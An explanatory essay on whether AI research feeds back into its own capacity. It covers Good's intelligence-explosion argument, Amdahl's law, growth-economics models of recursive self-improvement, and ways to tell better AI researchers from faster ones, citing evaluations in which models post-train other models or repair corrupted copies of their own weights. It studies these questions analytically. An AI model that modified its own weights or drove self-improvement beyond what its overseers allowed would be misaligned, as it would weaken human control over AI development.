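# How the results of AI research feed back into the capacity to do AI research

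## What does it mean for AI research to improve its own researchers?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The leading companies now give much of the work to their own models, which write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 calls this practice *AI R&D automation*. It may create a loop, since more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. Such a loop, if it ever runs without human intervention, is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

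Scientists in other fields use AI too, but AI research is unusual because its results can improve the researchers themselves. AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold can give a biologist a good prediction in minutes. The prediction doesn't make the biologist any better at choosing which protein to study or at reading an ambiguous result, and if a new drug comes out of the work, it won't make AlphaFold more intelligent.

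If an AI researcher finds a better way to train language models, their company can use it to train a more capable model, then have that model look for further improvements in training, among other tasks. The discovery would then have improved one of the company's own researchers, the model. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. According to *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the news site Transformer, Google DeepMind designed AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025, to improve algorithms, including those used to train the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

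"Changed" could refer to researcher quality or to research throughput, though. *Researcher quality* is the expected research gain from one experiment and one hour of work, and it depends on how well researchers choose, design and interpret experiments. *Research throughput* is the number of ideas that a laboratory implements and tests in a given time. A laboratory that doubles its throughput at the same quality tests twice as many ideas of the same sort. AlphaFold gave biology a similar gain in throughput. One could therefore argue that AI research differs from natural science only where its results raise researcher quality, and that everything else is ordinary automation. Whether that is true depends on how the results feed back into the research.

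### Training, running and testing a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant.

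*Post-training* makes the model useful. It includes what the Belfer Center at Harvard calls instruction tuning, in which the model trains on tasks paired with good answers until it follows instructions. It also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics.

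Running the finished model is called *inference*. The weights no longer change, but every token takes computing power, and the developer can run many copies in parallel or let each copy reason longer before answering. Engineers build agents that work on a task for hours by wrapping the model in a *scaffold*, software that supplies prompts, tools and a memory and controls when the model runs again. The same model can do much better or worse research depending on its scaffold.

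Researchers normally test a new idea, such as a different rule for adjusting the weights, on small models first, because it would be rash to start with the largest. They train small models with and without the change, compare them, repeat the test at a larger size, and only then use the winning idea in a major training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers work, describes a process that also includes writing the tests used to evaluate a model, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, and catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. All these steps have to go right together, since even an excellent idea is worth little if the evaluation cannot detect the improvement.

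Computing power, or *compute*, therefore has three uses in a laboratory. *Training compute* goes into producing a final model, *inference compute* into running models, and *experimental compute* into testing research ideas. These uses compete because much the same chips can serve all three. Chips can also move quickly from one job to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. This shift between models doesn't prove that a laboratory can move chips as easily between training, inference and experiments, but it does suggest that compute saved in one place seldom stays idle.

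Researchers can also get more out of the compute they have. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it triples when a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, cites estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that took 900 chips running for a month would take 100 of the same chips running for a month two years later.

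*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm counts as if it were a larger stock of chips. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound. The source of each factor matters most for feedback. AI research produces the algorithmic factor directly, while most of the rise in spending comes from investors.

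We also need a measure of AI capability itself. Developers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but a benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical procedure assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This makes it possible to compare old and new models that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues call the general technique benchmark stitching and consider it a sound basis for extrapolating trends. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the index to measure progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.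 However, the ECI measures models, not the people or agents who made them, so a faster rise could reflect better researchers, more experiments or simply more chips.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI research could improve its own capacity is older than almost all of this technology. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He added, in a passage Salvaggio quotes, that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

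The argument depends mostly on the observation about design. Designing machines is a special case among intellectual activities because its product can also design machines. Playing chess and predicting the shape of a protein are intellectual activities too, but a machine that outdoes everyone at either one does not make the next machine any better. This is the general form of the contrast with AlphaFold, and it still seems right.

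Good's argument does not establish that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He starts from a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task, so his argument doesn't cover a model that writes code superbly but picks research directions badly, which is roughly what laboratories have had to work with. He also gives little support for the step from better machines to an explosion. Progress keeps speeding up only if each generation improves the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Whether it does is a quantitative question of the kind economists study with growth models. Designing a machine is also only partly intellectual work, because the design has to be tested, and testing takes chips and time however intelligent the designer is.

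Salvaggio also doubts that getting better at code means models are improving in the other ways their own development requires. Models can be expected to become very good at code because a computer can check it, which suits reinforcement learning. Salvaggio adds that a company's agents are copies of the same trained model, and suspects that, left alone, they will converge on the same tasks and ideas. This second worry looks more like an engineering problem than a barrier, and Salvaggio concedes that supplying the missing diversity is "not an impossible task". The first is more serious, since it implies that models could make large, visible progress at code without improving in those other ways.

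### The natural-science analogy

The *natural-science analogy* is a more sober view of AI in research, based on what AI has done in other fields. In biology, AI speeds up some steps, and the steps it doesn't speed up then set the pace. A chemist may get a promising molecule sooner, but cells still grow at their own rate and a clinical trial still takes years. On this view, AI research will follow the same pattern. Coding will get faster, perhaps enormously faster, but other steps will soon limit the pace.

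The arithmetic behind this is known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the steps have to follow one another, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If writing code and running experiments take up 80% of a project's time and AI does both ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

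AI companies accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. It also says that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed. AI systems that do research can't rely on reasoning alone, either. In many fields even the best experts need trial and error, with the result of one experiment shaping the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint serial experimentation. The paper raises it as a limit on how quickly AI's skill at AI research would carry over to other fields, but it also applies within AI research, where even a brilliant agent has to wait three weeks for a three-week training run to finish.

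Where the analogy may fail is in treating $p$ as fixed. AlphaFold will never take over the clinical trial. A general-purpose language model is different, because the model that writes code this year may have a successor that chooses experiments next year, and the work on code may help to bring that successor about. The ceiling of 5 in the example holds only for as long as the last fifth of the work stays out of AI's reach. (Natural science has some feedback of its own, since discoveries lead to better instruments, so the difference may turn out to be one of degree.)

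Toner and colleagues found this disagreement alive among specialists. Their report came out of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It sets out several pictures of how automation might go:

- On the *Amdahl's law* picture, AI takes over certain activities but never the whole process, and human beings stay closely involved.
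- On the *expanding pie* picture, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.
- On the *productivity-multiplier* picture, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck. This ends in an explosion if the improvements compound, and in a fizzle if research yields too little for the effort and compute it consumes.

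The natural-science analogy is essentially the Amdahl picture. The fizzle is a separate case, in which capabilities level off even if AI automates much of the research, because few affordable discoveries remain.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will decide between these pictures in good time, because each side can explain away evidence that the other finds convincing. When models were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software tools around the models. Much of the dispute is over whether the remaining tasks are like those already automated. A growing list of automated tasks impresses only people who think they are. Someone who thinks that AI has so far taken the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check will conclude only that research will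 reach its next obstacle sooner.

### What models do now, and what people still decide

Toner and colleagues divide AI research roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, make it more efficient and assemble data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas are worth the compute. In mid-2025, AI helped most with the engineers' work. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours by hand. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute described agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. So AI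 has begun to do some of the scientists' work, but what people have kept is largely *research taste*, the ability to tell in advance which questions and experiments will be worth the effort.

Researchers already delegate a large amount of work to AI agents. OpenAI calculates that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not it produces anything useful, so the ratio doesn't measure how much research the agents did. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what they wrote.

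Success rates are more informative. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's November estimate that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied widely around the average, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The low figure is for engineering, supposedly easier to automate than science, so the distinction between the two is a poor guide to what is hard for agents. OpenAI itself says humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

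### Five routes back into research

"AI improves AI" covers several processes that all start with a result of AI research but otherwise have little in common. Such a result can feed back into the research process by at least five routes. The last column of the table gives the obvious first guess at what each route does, and some of these guesses may well be wrong.

| Result of AI research | Where it re-enters research | First effect (a guess) |
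|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Researchers use it in their agents, which write code, run experiments and propose ideas | Both |
| A more efficient training algorithm | The next training run gets more capability from the same compute, and test runs cost less | Both |
| Cheaper inference | The same budget pays for more copies of an agent, or for longer reasoning by each copy | Throughput |
| Better training data | The next model learns from it in pretraining or post-training | Quality |
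| Better infrastructure code and chip design | Training runs and experiments go faster and fail less often | Throughput |

The word "first" matters because an effect can change in kind as it feeds back into research. For example, an employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. One person could not have built nearly that many without the tools. The immediate gain was only in throughput, because the tools produced much more of the same kind of work. But if the environments are good, the model that trains in them may become a better researcher, which is a gain in quality.

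The obvious use for cheaper inference is to run more agents, increasing throughput, but a laboratory might instead let a single agent think for longer about which experiment to run. Faster infrastructure frees chips, which the laboratory can use for a larger model or for more small tests. The choice is even starker with an efficient training algorithm, which can produce either a more intelligent researcher or an experiment that needs less compute, depending on how managers divide the compute.

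A result's effect on research depends at least as much on what the laboratory does with it as on the nature of the result. The pace of progress isn't enough to determine that effect either. If a laboratory's models start to improve twice as fast, its agents may have become better at choosing experiments, or they may be running twice as many experiments of the same quality as before, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

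## How can a better researcher be told apart from a faster one?

A laboratory can tell a better researcher from a faster one by testing its old and new research agents under the same limits. Each agent tries to improve the same training method with 20 training runs and the same fixed amount of experimental compute. Researcher quality has risen if the new agent's expected gain is larger, but if it wins only when it can run more experiments than the old agent, its advantage is throughput.

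Both the compute and the number of experiments have to stay the same. An agent with a fixed amount of compute but no limit on the number of runs could split it into 200 tiny runs, and part of its lead would come from testing more ideas. An agent limited to 20 runs but with no limit on compute could make each run bigger. The word "expected" also matters, because one lucky idea can decide a single comparison. The laboratory would have to repeat the test on many problems and average the results.

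The logic is easier to see with progress written as a product:

$$\text{progress per month} = n \times q,$$

where $n$ is the number of experiments per month and $q$ is the average gain from one experiment. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments a month, and 2 of them turn up a way to save 1% of training compute. That makes about 2% a month. A faster agent that runs 200 experiments with the same rate of success makes about 4%. So does a better agent that still runs 100 but chooses them well enough for 4 to succeed. Restrict both to 100 experiments, though, and the faster agent drops back to 2% while the better one stays at 4%.

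Choosing ideas is only part of $q$. A new training method often needs a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), and a researcher who forgets to change it may reject a good idea because of an accurate measurement of a poorly tuned run. A researcher who spots the mistake learns more from the same run.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes close to this test. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

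Random assignment is a strength here because it stops the best researchers from picking the best model. But METR compared hours of human work, and a person whose model writes code faster can try more changes in an hour. The 1.8 figure could come from throughput, quality or both. Giving each participant the same number of timed runs, say 30, would separate the two. The choice of task probably favours throughput as well. A script's running time is easy to measure, so participants have less need to judge in advance which changes are worth trying.

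### The Jones equation

The fixed-experiment test compares researchers at one moment. Tracking a better researcher's effect over time requires an equation relating research effort to progress, and the standard one comes from growth economics. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected to the "scale effect", the prediction of many models at the time that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. This prediction didn't fit the record of industrialised economies, so Jones proposed a modified model in which growth can stay steady while research effort increases.

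Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this model to AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the improvement in it per unit of time, and $L$ the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The speed of improvement depends on how many researchers are working and how much researchers have already found. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers speed up improvement. Doubling their number doubles the speed if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

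The role of $\beta$ is clearer in percentages. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate,

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

which falls as $A$ rises whenever $\beta$ is positive. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Once efficiency has quadrupled, the same staff produce only half the percentage growth they used to, and the laboratory has to double its staff to get back to the old rate. Something like this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort.

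$L$ in this equation is the quantity of labour, and the equation has no term for its quality. A researcher who is twice as good can be counted as two researchers, but this assumes the difference in quality instead of measuring it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out and uses only experimental compute as the input, partly to simplify the model. This is reasonable for studying a slowdown in the supply of chips, but it means the predicted rate of progress wouldn't change if a laboratory replaced all its researchers with better ones.

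### From efficiency to capability and back

Jones's equation already contains a small feedback loop, because today's efficiency affects how easy the next improvement is. Cunningham and colleagues add the loop people usually mean when they talk about AI improving itself. They draw it as a graph in which each arrow, or edge, runs from an input to whatever it helps produce. An edge's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

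One edge runs from efficiency to capability, because a model's capability $C$ depends on its effective compute, which includes algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's data suggest that an extra factor of ten in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues define $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, so the elasticity is about 6.5, meaning that 1% more efficiency gives roughly 6.5% more $C$. That is a small gain, equal to 0.065 of an ECI point. The estimate also assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale of training, but there is some evidence that larger runs gain more.

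The next edge runs from capability to research effort $R$, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. More capable agents add more to $R$. This edge is the hardest to measure and matters most for telling better researchers from faster ones. The last edge runs from research effort back to efficiency, as in the Jones equation, with $R$ in place of $L$.

The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because each edge of the graph scales the percentage change it receives. For example, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 6.5%. If each 1% rise in capability raises research effort by 0.1%, effort rises by 0.65%. If each 1% rise in effort makes improvements arrive 0.8% faster, they then arrive 0.52% faster, which is $6.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8$. If any of the elasticities is zero, the loop has no effect.

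Multiplying the two elasticities also removes the dependence on the choice of scale. If $C$ were the square root of $e^{\text{ECI}}$, the elasticity of capability to efficiency would halve to 3.25. But a 1% increase in capability would correspond to twice as large a gain in ECI, so the elasticity of research effort to capability would double to 0.2, and the product would still be 0.52.

For progress to keep speeding up on its own, the two loops together must be stronger than 1:

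$$\underbrace{(1-\beta)}_{\text{old ideas affect new ones}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}_{\text{AI helps AI research}} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and the other two symbols follow the same pattern. Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides leaves a simpler condition: the AI loop has to be stronger than $\beta$. A loop of strength 0.52 would give self-sustaining acceleration if $\beta$ were 0.4, and would fizzle out if $\beta$ were 0.7. (Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration puts the real loop too low for now, though getting stronger.)

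A feedback loop doesn't necessarily speed up growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output. Its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. When the inputs have doubled to 400, an output of 40 keeps growth at 1%, while an output of 80 raises it to 2%. Growth speeds up only if output more than doubles each time inputs double.

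The elasticities can also change. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' extensions, AI improves only one of two algorithms that training needs. As in Amdahl's law, the other algorithm then takes up a growing share of the compute, so the loop may be strong at first and then weaken, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Shortages of human judgement, experimental compute, inference compute or data could also weaken it. Some other extensions add loops through the economy, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Others separate the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to everyone else. AI could get very good at the narrow skill without improving nearly as fast at the rest.

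Faster coding and a better choice of experiments both strengthen the graph's edge from capability to research effort, so the graph doesn't separate quality from throughput. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste among the things they still have to model.

### How many copies is one ECI point worth?

They do offer a way to trade quality against quantity. They write effective AI labour as

$$N = K C^{\gamma},$$

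where $K$ is the inference compute available for research and $\gamma$ sets how much capability is worth. If a copy of the model costs the same to run as before, $K$ is proportional to the number of copies. (A more capable model often costs more, in which case the same chips run fewer copies.) With $\gamma = 0$, only the number of copies would matter. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more copies of a weak model it takes to match one copy of a strong one.

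Cunningham and colleagues put $\gamma$ at about 0.15 to 0.3, drawing on 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson on trading training compute for inference compute. An extra ECI point multiplies $C$ by $e$, and therefore $N$ by $e^{\gamma}$, so it has the same effect as 16 to 35% more copies. Matching the effect of ten times as many copies takes a capability gain of $\ln 10 / \gamma$, or about 8 to 15 ECI points.

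| Change | Equivalent if $\gamma = 0.15$ | Equivalent if $\gamma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more ECI point | 1.16 times as many copies | 1.35 times as many copies |
| 16 more ECI points | 11 times as many copies | 122 times as many copies |
| 10 times as many copies | 15 more ECI points | 8 more ECI points |

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 16-point gap separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. Under the formula, one copy of Opus 4.8 is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 11 and 122 copies of 3.7 Sonnet. The spread comes entirely from doubling $\gamma$, because its effect compounds over every point of the gap. The estimate of $\gamma$ combines separate studies of different tasks and older models, so the true value for research could easily lie outside the range.

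More AI labour doesn't raise research effort in proportion, because laboratories also need people and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues use spending to estimate the weight of AI labour in research effort. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, a further dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys, and each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. If inference took 20% of the research budget, a 1% rise in $N$ would raise research effort by 0.2%, and one ECI point would raise it by about 3 to 6%. The 20% is only an example, because the companies publish almost nothing about this share.

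### Labour and experimental compute

Chips and researchers need each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why: researchers with no compute never learn which of their ideas work, while compute with no researchers has no experiments worth running. The simplest formula with this property is the *Cobb–Douglas* form, which economists have long used to combine labour and capital. Applied to AI research, it makes progress proportional to

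$$L^{a} E^{1-a},$$

where $E$ is experimental compute and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of progress to labour. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling only one of them helps less, but it always helps.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the exponents at 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Tenfold labour with the same compute gives $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5 times the progress. Tenfold compute with the same labour gives 2.8 times, and multiplying both by ten gives 10 times. These figures are for algorithmic progress only. Greenblatt attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so tenfold labour with the same compute would make overall progress about 2.7 times as fast. That is the initial speed, which falls as the easy ideas run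 out, an effect represented by $\beta$ in Jones's equation.

The exponents are informed guesses, and nobody has measured them well. An earlier comment of Greenblatt's, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, shows how one can arrive at such numbers. From some guesses and a few poll questions, Greenblatt judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. Since $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5, the exponent on compute is 0.4, leaving 0.6 for labour. In the later piece Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible. Ten times the labour would give about 5 times the progress with an exponent of 0.7, but only about 2 times with 0.3.

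*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses equal exponents of one half for labour and experimental compute. If compute stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour.

Greenblatt and Cotra both take "nine times the labour" to mean that the existing researchers do everything nine times faster, including reading, thinking and holding meetings. Having nine times as many researchers would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and often wait for one another's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a tenfold speed-up of this kind by hiring any number of people.

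This makes it risky to put the number of AI copies, $N$, straight into Greenblatt's formula. If ten parallel copies were equivalent to only a 3.2-fold gain in speed (the square root of ten), progress would rise by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.5. The square root is only an illustration, but some such reduction has to apply whenever a laboratory adds copies instead of speeding up the ones it has.

Cobb–Douglas may also overstate what labour can do, because it allows unlimited researchers to produce unlimited progress from a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats it as the borderline case of a more general formula. It falls between cases where labour can largely replace compute and cases where the two are complements, so that whichever is scarce eventually limits the rate of progress.

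If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute limits how fast AI software can progress, however much labour is added. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates this limit, giving labour and compute equal weight. It uses a parameter $\rho$ that is 0 for Cobb–Douglas and becomes more negative as the inputs depend more on each other. The maximum is twice today's speed at $\rho = -1$, about 6 times at $-0.4$, and 32 times at $-0.2$. Estimates from economics range from $-1.2$ to $-0.15$, which puts the maximum between about 2 and about 100 times today's speed. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question for AI companies using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

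These formulas hold compute fixed but not the number of experiments, so they meet only half of the fixed-experiment test. They give the same 3.5-fold gain for ten times the labour whether it comes from splitting the same compute into many smaller runs, which is throughput, or from running the same number of experiments and planning each one far more carefully, which is quality.

The difference matters most if there is a ceiling. A laboratory that adds labour to a fixed stock of chips will eventually have no chips left for more experiments. A researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment doubles the value of every chip-hour, even when chips are short. What one experiment can reveal is presumably limited too, but that limit is separate from the ceilings above and can't be inferred from them.

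### Insights that more copies can't reach

The formula $N = K C^{\gamma}$ also implies that enough copies of a weaker model can match any more capable one. With the numbers above, 122 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet should always be enough to replace one Opus 4.8. This may be about right for fixing a long list of small, separate bugs, but it seems very doubtful for finding the one assumption that has misled a whole line of research.

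Suppose that each copy of a weak model has a probability $p$ of hitting on a certain idea, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ copies finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each copy of a model has a probability $p$ of one in a thousand of finding an idea, a thousand independent copies have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If $p$ is zero because the idea depends on a concept the model can't grasp, even a million copies have no chance. The copies also aren't independent if Salvaggio is right that they tend to converge on the same ideas.

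Even when $p$ is above zero, someone has to recognise the good idea. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, and many weak copies may then do very well. In much of AI research, however, checking an idea means running an experiment. If a thousand copies produce a thousand proposals and the laboratory can run only 20 experiments, the right proposal will probably be among the 980 left out unless somebody picks well. More copies could help a little with the picking, for instance by voting, but mostly they add more proposals to choose from. The test therefore fixes the number of experiments, so that a researcher cannot succeed by trying everything.

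Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that they don't need the formula to hold across large gaps. To judge whether progress is accelerating now, they need to know only how a small gain in capability affects research effort, which researchers could measure directly without knowing how intelligence and numbers trade off in general. If a new model had insights that no number of copies of its predecessor could reach, the measured effect would be larger. But nobody has a good measurement yet, so the estimate still depends on $\gamma$.

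Whitfill, one of the paper's co-authors, has suggested in an online discussion that effective labour should in general be a function of the number of human researchers, the quantity of AIs the laboratory can run, and the quality of the AIs it has trained. Such a function could let more AIs substitute for better ones in debugging but not in choosing a research direction. The value of an ECI point would then depend on what was holding the laboratory back. If it lacked workers, a point might well be worth the 16 to 35% more copies that the formula gives. If it lacked good ideas, a point could be worth far more than that, or almost nothing if the new model had improved only at the kind of work the laboratory could already do.

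## How does a more capable model become a better AI researcher?

A model with a higher ECI score is a better researcher only if it has improved at the parts of research that were limiting the laboratory's progress. Research has at least six steps: choosing a question, designing a test, implementing it, diagnosing any failure, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do next. Epoch AI divides research more finely into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far it thinks current AI automates it, but six steps are enough to separate quality from throughput.

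Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it saw the easy problems first. Testing this requires two training runs that differ only in the order of the problems, and code to sort them. The first run goes badly because a bug in the sorting code puts all the geometry at the end. After the researcher fixes the bug, the easy-first order scores one point higher. That could be luck, so the researcher has to decide whether to repeat the test, try a larger model or drop the idea.

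| Step | What a more capable model can change | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Fewer hopeless ideas get a training run | Quality |
| Designing the test | The comparison is fair, and large enough to detect the effect | Quality |
| Implementing it | Code takes less time to write and has fewer hidden bugs | Mostly throughput |
| Diagnosing failure | The researcher finds the cause after fewer attempts | Both |
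| Interpreting the result | Luck and bugs pass for discoveries less often | Quality |
| Deciding what comes next | Dead ends use up fewer runs | Quality |

Implementation is the step where a more capable model helps mostly by working faster, though it also helps by writing better code. A bug that crashes the program wastes an hour, but one that lets it run and do the wrong thing can make a researcher abandon a good idea, which lowers the average gain from an experiment.

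A model can also become a much better researcher by making fewer mistakes, even without brilliant ideas, because an error at any one step can ruin the whole project. If each of the six steps has an independent 80% chance of going right, all six go right in $0.8^6$, or 26%, of projects. At 95% a step, the figure is 74%. These figures are too low because researchers catch and correct some of their mistakes, but *EXP-Bench*, a 2025 test built from 461 tasks in 51 AI papers, found a similar pattern. Agents scored 20 to 35% on individual aspects such as the design or implementation of an experiment, but produced a complete experiment that ran in only 0.5% of cases.

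### Implementing and diagnosing

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that automation in the near term would be in coding.

Companies now test their models on this kind of work before release. OpenAI has an internal set of tests based on real research tasks. According to a statement quoted in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips), tuning training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's benchmark for recursive self-improvement, a large step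 for one generation. But a single score over such different tasks can't show whether Sol got better at finding the cause of a bug or just at writing code. Another limitation is that most of the tasks come with a clear goal.

The episode in The Decoder's headline is also an example of implementation. Given a short prompt, Sol found the training configuration, picked the chips and ran the script that post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. This saved people a lot of work, but it isn't the same as inventing a post-training method. An OpenAI employee later qualified the story.

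Diagnosis is harder to isolate, but an experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Fan and colleagues took four sizes of the same open model (2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights) and gave each one a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any mathematics problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. It could write code to inspect and change the copy's weights, but it could not train the copy and could run it at most 20 times.

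The smallest model made no changes to its damaged copy. The 4-billion-parameter model tested its edits against the damaged copy 12 times and the 9-billion-parameter model did so 17 times, but both copies still solved nothing. The largest model needed only 9 tests to bring its copy up to 33% on new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It had looked for the matrix whose largest weight was most out of proportion to the rest, and found one with a weight 1,397 times the median. In a related task, where the models tried to improve their own undamaged weights, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly guessed, adding random noise and then trying again.

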